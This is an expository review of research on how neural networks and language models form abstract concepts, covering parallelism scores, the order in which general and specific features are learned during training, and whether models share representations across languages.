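A network prepared with both single rules and pairs scored 92% on the full tasks without having practised any of them. During preparation, the parallelism score and the accuracy on full tasks rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues take this as evidence that abstract representations improve performance, but both measures would rise during successful training even if neither caused the other. Adding single rules to the preparation with pairs also raised accuracy from 71% to 92% without a significant increase in the parallelism score, so something else must have improved.

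The preparation also gave the networks part of the answer, because the researchers knew that the tasks consisted of three kinds of rule and taught the networks those parts. They acknowledge this dependence on prior knowledge. They also trained a network on 60 of the 64 combinations with no preparation, which is a better test of learning from many tasks. It got 96% right on the other four. It had apparently learned the rules from the full tasks, though it needed up to about four times as many examples as the prepared network.

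*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models do more than memorise surface patterns by measuring transfer between tasks that share only abstract structure. The main task was to translate English-like sentences into formulas that state who did what to whom. Some models first trained on a task with the same grammar but entirely different words. Others first trained with those different words too, but with the word order of the formulas reversed. All the models then trained on the main task and were tested on sentences with structures that this training had not covered.

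| Model | No earlier practice | Same grammar, different words | Changed grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-2 | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |

Practice with the changed grammar did not help, so the gain did not come from extra training or familiarity with the format. The models had learned something about the grammar that did not depend on the words, and An and colleagues traced it to a few attention heads in the middle layers. A single earlier task was enough, but both models had already learned to predict a great deal of ordinary text. Learning to predict text turned out to be critical, and it may have supplied the variety that a single task lacks.

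### Giving each concept its own place in the network

In all these networks, researchers have to look for concepts in the activity of a layer. Another approach gives each concept its own list of numbers from the start. *A multitask model of concept learning and generalization* (Muller and Piantadosi, 2024) proposes a model of human thinking in which a network learns each concept's numbers from observations in several domains. Because every domain uses the same numbers for a concept, what the network learns about the concept in one familiar domain can carry over to another.

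*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, a network with two parts. The task module takes a photograph and outputs yes or no. The concept module takes 20 numbers that stand for a category and converts them into multipliers that strengthen some of the task module's units and weaken others. Given the numbers for *apple*, the task module detects apples. Training alternates between adjusting the weights, which all the categories share, and adjusting each category's numbers. For 1,000 categories of photograph, accuracy on new images ranged from 86% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%.

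This separation lets one network pass a concept to another. Guo and colleagues trained a teacher network on 100 categories and a student network on 99 of them. They then trained a third network to translate the teacher's numbers into the student's, and used it to pass on the missing category. Across 100 teacher-student pairs, the student recognised the new category with 73% accuracy on average, without any change to its weights. Accuracy was similar, at 75%, when the numbers came from how words occur together in text and the networks had learned the other 99 categories from numbers of that kind.

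The student could use the teacher's concept only because the two networks had arranged their categories in partly similar ways. Some of that similarity probably arose because both received photographs through an image-recognition network that had already learned useful visual features. The categories are also concrete, and Guo and colleagues say that concepts such as *justice* pose further difficulties because they have no definite physical examples.

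CATS Net also differs from the shared-content account, because each of its tasks has its own concept and no concept forms out of several tasks. The numbers for different animals did end up close together, as did those for trees and those for furniture, so the relations between concepts reflect something more general. But the network has no separate concept of *animal*, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether it could use one.

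### Who chooses the tasks?

Johnston and Fusi defined their tasks in terms of five variables, and the networks recovered those variables, so a network can find a small set of variables when its tasks depend on them. Simulations cannot show whether everyday tasks also depend on a small set. A child's rules about danger might all depend on one variable, how likely a thing is to hurt somebody, or on many, such as heat, sharpness and poison, with no simple relation between them. If everyday tasks were mostly like the grid tasks, training on more of them would not produce abstract concepts.

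A network can also recover the variables without having a distinct concept of each. Because the tasks weighted the five properties at random, the training didn't favour colour over some mixture of colour and size. The hidden layer had a consistent direction for colour and an equally good one for every mixture. A person has a concept of colour but not of "0.6 × colour + 0.8 × size". A learner probably needs tasks that favour particular variables to single them out, as the digit network had when it classified digits directly as odd or even. Johnston and Fusi make a related prediction that researchers could test in animals. If the tasks depend on only three of five properties, the brain's representations of those three should become abstract, while the other two should remain readable from its activity but not in an abstract format.

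A learner might also get suitable tasks without anyone choosing them. Johnston and Fusi mention networks that learn to predict the results of their own actions and develop compact, possibly abstract representations of their surroundings. Predicting the result of each possible action amounts to many tasks about the same objects. A baby who drops, bites and bangs a spoon is in a similar position. Properties of the spoon, such as its weight and hardness, help to predict the results, and no experimenter had to select them.

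## How does abstraction develop during training, and do general concepts come first?

If a network builds abstract concepts from specific categories, it should learn the specific categories first. For example, it should distinguish canaries from salmon before it has any representation of *animal*. The strict version of the shared-content account requires this order, so a network that learned *animal* first would be evidence against it. The looser version allows either order.

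### Why a network can learn *animal* before *canary*

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) worked out mathematically how a simple network learns facts about living things. The network receives an item and has to output its properties. The example below slightly extends theirs.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
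| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network is linear, so its units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, and it has one hidden layer. The hidden layer doesn't expand what a linear network can compute, but it changes how the network learns. The network is also simple enough to solve exactly.

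A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into independent patterns. One captures what holds for living things in general, and the others distinguish animals from plants, canary from salmon, and oak from rose. Each pattern's strength, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for. In this table, the strengths depend only on how many properties the items share. Each item has three properties and shares two with the other member of its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. The squared strength of the distinction between animals and plants is therefore 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and for canary and salmon it is 3 − 2 = 1.

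Let a be how much of a distinction the network has learned so far. It starts near zero and ends at s. With a hidden layer, it grows at the rate

2a(s − a) / τ

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The factor a is there because the weights into the hidden layer can learn a distinction only as fast as the weights out of it allow, and vice versa. Growth is therefore slow at first and then speeds up, and it speeds up sooner for stronger distinctions. Without a hidden layer, the rate is just (s − a) / τ.

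Suppose a starts at a small value ε, and we count a distinction as learned once a is within ε of s. The learning time is then about

t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

with a hidden layer, and τ ln(s / ε) without one. For ε = 0.001, the times are as follows.

| Pattern | Strength | Time with a hidden layer | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things in general | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 3.0 τ | 7.9 τ |
| Animals and plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 4.3 τ | 7.5 τ |
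| Canary and salmon | 1 | 6.9 τ | 6.9 τ |
| Oak and rose | 1 | 6.9 τ | 6.9 τ |

Without a hidden layer, the network learns everything at about the same time. With one, it first learns what living things have in common, then separates animals from plants, and only then separates the individual items. For a while, it represents the canary and the salmon as animals but hardly distinguishes them. As a result, its estimate that salmon can fly wrongly rises from 0 to about 0.38, because one of the two animals flies, and falls back to 0 once the network can tell them apart. With smaller starting weights, the estimate gets closer to 0.5.

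The strict version predicts the opposite order. The network can't have built *animal* from *canary* and *salmon*, because it had barely begun to distinguish them. The account could still be right about what the concept contains, since the direction that separates animals from plants reflects what animals share, such as moving. But the network learns this directly from individual examples, without forming the narrower categories first. The looser version fits better, because predicting each property is a separate small task, and knowing whether something is an animal helps with several of them.

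### What decides which distinction comes first

The network learns stronger distinctions first, whether or not they are more general. In the four-item example, algebra shows that the network would separate the canary from the salmon first only if the canary had less in common with the salmon than with the oak. Saxe and colleagues show that in larger hierarchies, a network can learn a narrower distinction before a broader one. For instance, if birds and fish are very unlike each other, it can learn to tell them apart before it learns *animal*.

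*Dangerous* may be a concept of this kind. Bleach and lemonade are both bottled liquids, so bleach has more in common with lemonade than with a hot stove. But the strength of a distinction also depends on how many things it applies to. One property that splits 100 things evenly makes as strong a distinction as ten properties that all split ten things in the same way. *Dangerous* covers more things than *bottle*, but those things share fewer properties, so either could be the stronger distinction under the theory, depending on the number of things and properties.

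The theory also gives a partial answer to Cassirer's objection that a learner seems to need a concept before it can tell which similarities matter. The network learns a category's members and its important properties together, so neither has to come first. Suppose a category contains K of the N items in the world and is associated with J of the M properties. Its members have each of these properties with probability p, and every other combination of item and property occurs with probability q. The network can begin to detect the category if

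(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KJ / √(NM) > 1

For example, a category might include 40 of 1,000 items and 40 of 1,600 properties, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. The first factor is then 1 and the second is about 1.26, so the network can identify the category, though not perfectly. Each member has only about 24 of the 40 properties, and no property has to be shared by all 40 members. The network can therefore learn a category based on family resemblance, as long as the overlap is large enough.

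### From squares in general to red squares

A network can learn to separate squares from circles without representing *square* identically in every colour. Yang and colleagues used a similar mathematical approach to work out how the parallelism score changes during training.

Their analysis splits the average responses to the four coloured shapes into parts. Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Any set of four responses can then be written as

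response = average + sS + cC + scI

S is the effect of shape and C is the effect of colour. I is the interaction, which is whatever is special to particular combinations. The step from circle to square is 2(S + I) in red and 2(S − I) in blue, so the interaction is what makes the two steps differ. If S and I are at right angles, the parallelism score for shape is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |I|² / |S|²

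The two-unit layer from earlier has no interaction, so its score is 1. In the four-unit layer, S and I are the same size, so ν is 1 and the score is 0.

The pictures themselves have a ratio νx, and the correct outputs, or targets, have a ratio νy. If the network only has to report shape and colour separately, νy is 0. If it also has to produce something extra for particular combinations, νy is higher. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that the score for the hidden layer eventually settles at

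(1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

| νx | νy | Score for the inputs | Score for the targets | Final score for the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

In the first row, νxνy is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1, so the score is 0.9 / 1.1. The second row is the case where Wang and colleagues proved that the best solution is fully abstract. Under the formula, even a small interaction in the targets prevents a perfect score unless the inputs have no interaction.

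The square root comes from how the parts grow. If λ is the squared size of a part in the hidden layer, in suitable units, it grows at a rate proportional to

λ × (its strength in the inputs) × (its strength in the targets) / (1 + λ)²

While λ is small, it grows exponentially. With νxνy = 0.01, shape's growth rate is 100 times the interaction's, so the hidden layer soon represents shape in nearly the same way in both colours. Once λ is large, the denominator slows the growth, and λ increases with the square root of the product of the two strengths. Shape reaches this stage first and the interaction then partly catches up, so the parallelism score rises above its final value and then falls.

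The size of the starting weights determines how high it rises. The scores below come from the exact solution for νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04. Shape and interaction start at the same size in both columns, but the starting weights in the last column are 100 times as large as those in the other.

| Training time | Score with small starting weights | Score with large starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
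| 10 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 500,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With small starting weights, the score stays close to 1 for so long that a researcher could easily mistake this stage for the end point. The network again learns from general to specific, first treating all squares alike and only later representing what is special about red ones. This order requires νxνy to be less than 1. If the interaction is stronger than that, it grows faster than shape does.

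Additional layers bring the final score closer to that of the targets. With L hidden layers, the ratio of interaction to shape in the last one is

νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1))

With νx and νy held fixed, the final score rises from 0.82 with one hidden layer to 0.89 with four and 0.91 with nine, and it can't exceed 0.92. Within one network, the score changes gradually from layer to layer. Depth therefore makes a representation more abstract only when the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

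The functions that most networks apply to their weighted sums tend to have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, two common kinds never raise a positive score and usually lower it. One of them, ReLU, also makes the result of training depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. Targets with no interaction guarantee a score of 1 in a linear network, but with ReLU they do so only if νx is at most 1. When νx is much larger, the score approaches −1. So separate labels for shape and colour may not be enough to produce a high score if the pictures differ mainly by the combination of the two.

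### The rise and fall in trained networks

These proofs rely on strong simplifications, such as assuming that there are only two properties and that the output weights are always the best possible for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary image networks on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres that varied in size, orientation and background. In a small convolutional network trained on targets with νy = 0.125, the parallelism score for shape rose, then fell, and levelled off well below 1. In another set of networks, larger starting weights lowered the highest score reached during training, and more layers raised the final score, as the theory predicts.

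They also tested two large pretrained models, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. In each test, they removed the nonlinear function from one part of a layer and measured the layer's resulting activity. In DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers. In Gemma 4, they looked at the step from a word to its translation, using 80 word pairs for each of 18 language pairs. The average score rose from 0.207 to 0.242, with increases for every language pair. Probe accuracy on new words rose only from 94.4% to 95.3%.

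These results support the claim that such functions make representations less abstract, but they don't show how the representations developed, because both models had finished training. Gemma's scores also show that directions can be far from parallel and still similar enough for a probe to work on new words.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction about depth with existing recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in processing. The monkeys had seen boats, tables, fruits and animals. These four categories form the same kind of grid as the coloured shapes, because tables and animals have limbs, while fruits and animals are natural. The parallelism score was 0.68 higher in IT than in V4 for both properties.

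| Accuracy of a probe in the other context | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Has limbs | 37% | 60% |
| Natural | 39% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the probes did worse than chance in V4 and only moderately well in IT. The study also used only one category for each combination of properties. "Has limbs" was therefore tested only by comparing tables with boats and animals with fruits, which differ in many ways besides limbs.

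### Abstraction without labels

In all of these simulations, as in Johnston and Fusi's, the researchers chose what the network had to output. Ferry, Ching and Kawai had already studied training without labels in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023).

They trained small transformers to fill in missing squares on boards that each had one or more objects on a uniform background. An object was a fixed arrangement of symbols, much as a face is an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, and some larger objects were made up of smaller ones. The same symbol could appear in several objects. The training data didn't name the objects or mark which squares belonged together, but the networks learned to restore boards that were not in that data.

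In the middle of the network, the representations of different symbols converged if the symbols had the same role in the board's structure, such as being part of the same object. They separated again by the output, where the network had to name each symbol. When Ferry and colleagues manipulated these intermediate representations, the network's answers changed accordingly, so the network was using them. They also made a network describe each board in a small invented vocabulary and then rebuild the board from the description. The words corresponded almost one to one with the objects and other features the researchers had built into the boards.

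This is good evidence that a learner can form abstractions by predicting its input, without anyone labelling the categories. But each missing square is a small prediction problem, and many of these problems have the object in common, so the result doesn't show that tasks are irrelevant. The boards also came from a short list of objects, and ordinary experience may not have such a tidy structure.

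### From word pieces to grammar in language models

Language models learn from text that nobody has arranged into a hierarchy. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed features through the training of three small models, Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They trained crosscoders on activity from the middle layer at several points in training, so they could recognize the same feature from one point to the next.

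Their main test was whether the model preferred the correct verb, as in "the women are" over "the women is". Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of training, Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90%. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would change the preference for the correct verb. The table shows how the effect of some of Pythia's features was divided among three points in training. A value of 1 would mean a feature had an effect only at that point.

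| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and word pieces mattered early in training, and features for grammatical classes mattered later. This change continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy barely improved, so the model could already do the task well without some of its later, more general features. BLOOM, a multilingual model, changed similarly. Many of its early features responded to a single language, and by the end of training, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared more of their most influential features.

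In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training, with more complex patterns emerging later. In Claude, specific harmful-request features also seem to have formed before a general one.

This order looks like the one the strict version predicts, and the opposite of what happened with the canary and the salmon. But both results may have the same explanation, which is that a network first learns whatever reduces its errors most. In the example of living things, every item is equally common, so the network could start with *animal*. In text, a few words are extremely common and most are rare, so a feature for a single frequent word can reduce the loss more than a feature for a whole class of rarer ones. Single words are also easy to detect, because each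 token enters the network with its own list of numbers. A network trained on text could therefore start with "woman".

The order in which features appear also does not show that the general ones came from the specific ones. Bayazit and colleagues describe language-specific features as merging into shared ones, but a feature that fades while another grows could have been replaced instead. To show that they merged, researchers would have to prevent the specific features from forming and check whether the general one still appeared. Interpreting the features also involved some judgement, because people did it by reading the texts that activated them most.

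A model can also encode a concept before its answers show it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that a model's answers depend on its readout, the last set of weights, which turns hidden activity into scores for each possible next token. The readout also has to be learned. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers combined the same hidden activity with the readout from the end of training, the continuation was "are". The model had encoded that the subject was plural before its own readout could use the information.

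In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The features that mattered for Pythia's grammar were changing at the same time. Bayazit and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its effect on the output, so some general features could have been present at 1 billion tokens and only become influential as the readout changed. This is less likely to explain the features that gained influence long after 4 billion tokens.

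He and colleagues also found that broad categories of word meaning, such as nouns for animals, became readable from the readout's weights during this early period. They did not compare these categories with narrower ones, so the finding shows that some general categories appear early, but not that they appear before more specific ones.

### Broad features that last

Some evidence from the same family of models suggests that general concepts come first. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven points in the training of two Pythia models and matched features that responded to the same text. They compared features active in many places with features active in few.

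Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Of the features in the most broadly active quarter at the 1% mark, 43% survived to the end of training in the smaller model and 38% in the larger one. For the least broadly active quarter, the figures were 0.6% and 0.4%. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training, and more than half of these had appeared within the first 1%. Many narrower features that formed later were active in places where these long-lasting features were also active.

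The researchers also removed groups of features from the finished models and measured the increase in the loss.

| Features removed (about 50 in each group) | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Features at the same level of the hierarchy that did not last | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Features at the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The long-lasting features mattered most in both models, though the evidence is weaker for the smaller model, where the margins of error for the top two groups overlap. In the larger model, features at the bottom of the hierarchy mattered more than higher ones that did not last, so a high position alone did not make a feature important.

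A feature that is active in many places need not represent a general concept. In Stecher and colleagues' study, the long-lasting features that mattered most dealt with boundaries between bytes, the units in which computers store text. These boundaries occur throughout text but have little to do with concepts like *animal*. Stecher and colleagues also counted a feature as alive only if it was active in at least 0.5% of the text samples. A feature for canaries would almost never reach that threshold, so we can't tell from the study whether such features form before or after more general ones.

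A better comparison would probe the same model's hidden activity, rather than its answers, for *animal*, *bird* and *canary* throughout training, and account for how often the words occur. If *animal* became readable first even when its examples were no more frequent than those of *canary*, that would be strong evidence against the strict version in language models.

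## Do language models use the same concepts in every language?

A translation keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes almost all of its words, so researchers can use translations to test whether a model's concepts are abstract. If a feature responds to "small", "petit" and "小", it can't be responding to the spelling. English and Chinese are an especially useful pair because they have different scripts and few words in common. Names and numerals often stay the same in translation, though, so researchers should expect some overlap between languages even in a model that handles each one separately.

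### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. In all three languages, features for opposites and features for smallness together activated features for largeness. Other features represented the language of the text, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French, and helped the model produce a word in that language.

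The researchers then replaced each of these parts in turn.

| Features removed | Features added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Smallness | Heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The language of the prompt | Another language | A word for "large" in the new language |

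The first two rows are good evidence that the languages share features, since features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features changed the answer only at about four times their normal strength. That threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits a common mechanism, but an intervention this strong doesn't show how much the model relies on these features in ordinary use.

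The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence in all three to appear in the simplified diagrams. The example is also favourable, because the team got a satisfying explanation from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In a broader test, the researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, then measured how much the active features overlapped across the languages. The first and last layers had mostly language-specific features, while the middle layers shared more. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The gap between the models was especially large when Chinese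 was compared with English or French, where a common alphabet can't explain the overlap. With only two models, though, it's hard to know whether the gap came from size or from some other difference, such as training.

English still had a special role. The shared features for largeness often acted directly on the English words "large" and "big", but relied more on language-specific features to produce a word in French or Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's concepts are multilingual but its default output is English.

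### Grammar in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts such as *plural*, *past tense* and *feminine* in Llama 3 and Aya 23, two models with 8 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) each. Llama 3's training text was over 90% English, while Aya 23 was built for 23 languages. The researchers trained a probe for each concept in each language, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most affected each probe's output.

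For some concepts, these lists overlapped by up to 50% across languages. Two lists of 32 features overlap by about that much if they share 21. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages reduced the average performance of Llama's probes to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features had nearly the same effect, reducing it to 67%. The probes' performance therefore depended mostly on a small group of widely shared features.

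The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers trained their autoencoders mainly on English text. These could lack features that only Turkish or Finnish text needs. The researchers checked that the autoencoders could also rebuild the models' activity on other languages, but the autoencoders might do so less precisely, using the closest English features.

The shared features also affected what the models wrote. When the researchers turned up a past-tense feature while a model translated a Turkish sentence into English, "is showing" became "showed". When they turned up a feminine feature during a translation into German, the translation referred to two male politicians as women. These changes rarely affected other grammatical properties. But for some concepts, changing a single feature was often not enough to change the output, and some features that a probe relied on heavily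 had little influence on the model's writing.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) worked without the dictionary. They compared pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and searched for a single direction along which copying activity from one sentence to the other would change the verb the model predicted. They then copied activity along the same direction in other languages. The study covered 15 languages, three grammatical constructions (not all of which exist in every language), and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

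A direction found in one language usually worked in others, though less well than in its own. It still worked much better in other languages than on sentences with unrelated endings, such as "The man beside the car dog". The directions also worked on words that the researchers hadn't used to find them, so they seem to represent something more general than links between particular words and their translations, such as "is" and the Italian "è". They might represent whether the subject is plural, for example.

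### Does a model need English?

Since so much training text is in English, a model might form its concepts in English and then attach other languages to them. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this could be an advantage, because a model that learns one language very well may form robust abstractions that other languages can reuse. If it learns several languages equally, it may form separate versions of them for each language and never merge them.

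Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the effect of the language mixture by training their own models. Four models with 12 layers learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 90% to an equal 20%. Another learned from equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. The researchers then gave each feature a multilingual score:

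score = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's activity in each language. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In every 12-layer model, scores were low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. In the model trained without English, they peaked in layers 5 and 6. At least in these small models of about 178 million parameters, shared features developed without English, and also when the languages were trained equally so that none was dominant.

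Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared middle layers are a property of the architecture. This seems too strong, because they tested only transformers and so can't tell whether a different kind of network would share less. They also trained models with only four layers, and all the layers in those models had similar scores. A model may need a certain depth before its middle layers can specialise, but the smaller models also learned from translated children's stories instead of web text, which could explain the difference.

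In the 12-layer models, a few features in the last layers controlled the output language. Some were active on more than half of the tokens in their language. Replacing one language's features with another's made the corresponding word in the new language much more likely, though making it the model's top prediction usually took further adjustments. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of why models sometimes switch language mid-answer, similarly describes two interacting processes, one that maintains the language and one that represents the meaning.

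This division helps explain why a model can share concepts between languages and still do worse in some of them. The tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to recombine before the model could connect the word with a meaning. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the last layers. The model apparently had the concepts already, but had trouble converting words into concepts and concepts into words.

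### A model can share concepts and keep languages apart

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, question whether the middle layers are independent of language. They gave Llama 3.2 1B 400,000 sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the model's activity for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences produced activity closest to the average for their own language. A classifier could also use any layer's activity to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in, with an average F1 score between 0.88 and 0.91 (1 is perfect).

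Some sentences are the same in Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In the first layers, most of these were closer to the Portuguese average, but from the fourth layer on, they moved towards the Spanish average. So the model keeps information about which language a sentence is in in its middle layers, and seems to represent a sentence as being more like one language even when it could be either.

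These results are compatible with shared concepts. Suppose a layer has two units, one for size and one for language:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | (1, 5) | (1, −5) |
| "Large" | (−1, 5) | (−1, −5) |

The English word "small" is 2 units away from "large" but 10 away from "petit", so the words cluster by language. Yet the step from the word for "small" to the word for "large" is (−2, 0) in both languages, which gives a parallelism score of 1. Averaging thousands of sentences also removes most of what is particular to their meanings, so the comparison with averages detects language well but can't measure how much meaning the languages share. Martins and Dunn accept that the middle layers may contain concepts that don't depend on language, but their results rule out the idea that those layers contain only such concepts.

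Changing a text's script seems to affect a model's internal activity more than changing its word order. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons and dictionary features that were active mainly for one language. When they rewrote Hindi in the Latin alphabet, a largely different set responded. For languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet, the overlap between the sets for the original and rewritten text was usually below 0.3, and the overlap between the rewritten text and English was close to zero. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the shuffled text's overlap with the original was often above 0.7.

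The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, even though these could translate the rewritten text fairly well. But Verma and colleagues chose only units that respond to a particular language, which excluded any feature for *small* that responds in every language. Their results therefore show how models recognise languages, but not whether they have separate concepts for each script.

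Karne's comparison of Serbian in two alphabets is more relevant to concepts because it used features for topics. Most of these features still responded after the alphabet changed, though somewhat less reliably. A difference in script therefore reduces sharing, but by less than the results for language-specific units suggest.

### Swapping features between solutions to the same problem

Even if a feature is active in two languages, it may not have the same function in both. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Five models from four families attempted each problem in each language, writing out their reasoning. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it had solved correctly in all six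 languages, which left between 60 and 202.

They then chose the layers where the languages' activity was most alike and trained a sparse autoencoder on each, using 128 features to describe each pattern of activity. The *shared fraction* is the proportion of those 128 that are active in both of two languages. To test whether shared features are interchangeable, the researchers used a form of activation patching:

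1. They took a model's activity at the same distance from the end of its reasoning in two languages, say German and French, for the same problem.
2. They found the features that were active in both.
3. They replaced the German values of those features with the French ones and left the rest of the German activity unchanged.
4. They ran the remaining layers and measured how much the predictions for the next token changed at the end of the German reasoning.

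The researchers measured the change in predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. For example, if a swap changes the probabilities of the only two possible tokens from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. The researchers divided the divergence by the number of features swapped, so a lower figure means the features are more interchangeable.

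They also trained a second autoencoder for each layer, with an additional term that rewarded it for using similar features throughout all solutions to the same problem, regardless of language. This made the languages geometrically more similar in nearly every layer. If geometric similarity reliably indicated that features were interchangeable, swaps should then have become less disruptive.

| Model | Shared fraction | Shared fraction with the second autoencoder | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
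|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |

Swaps became less disruptive in only 39 of the 78 layers. They became more disruptive in every layer of Gemma and in most layers of Llama, even though Llama had the largest gains in similarity. The models hadn't changed, only the dictionaries used to describe them, so some of the agreement came from the method, as it did with the dictionaries trained jointly on several models.

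Gemma's very high shared fraction is also less impressive than it looks. In one layer, Bogdanov and Huang found that swapping in values from a different problem was no more disruptive than swapping in values from the same problem. Most of Gemma's shared features were active whatever the problem, so they can't have had much to do with the solution. Swaps were also disruptive, changing Gemma's most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. The average divergence was 1.58, as large as if a token's probability had fallen from 90% to 12% in the example above. The divergence per feature looked ordinary only because the researchers divided this average by about 114 features.

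The other models provide better evidence that some shared features reflect the particular problem. Across all the models, values from another problem, or values shuffled among the shared features, were more disruptive than the correct ones in 25 of 28 comparisons. But when the researchers examined the most consistently shared features in four of the models, these mostly had more to do with how people set out a solution than with mathematics. Some responded to the full stop after the answer, and others to the word that introduces it, such as "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish.

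Qwen's shared fraction may have kept rising towards the output because a model that has almost finished a maths problem is about to write a number, which is the same in all six languages. The studies of Claude and of Harrasse and colleagues' models instead found more language-specific features near the output.

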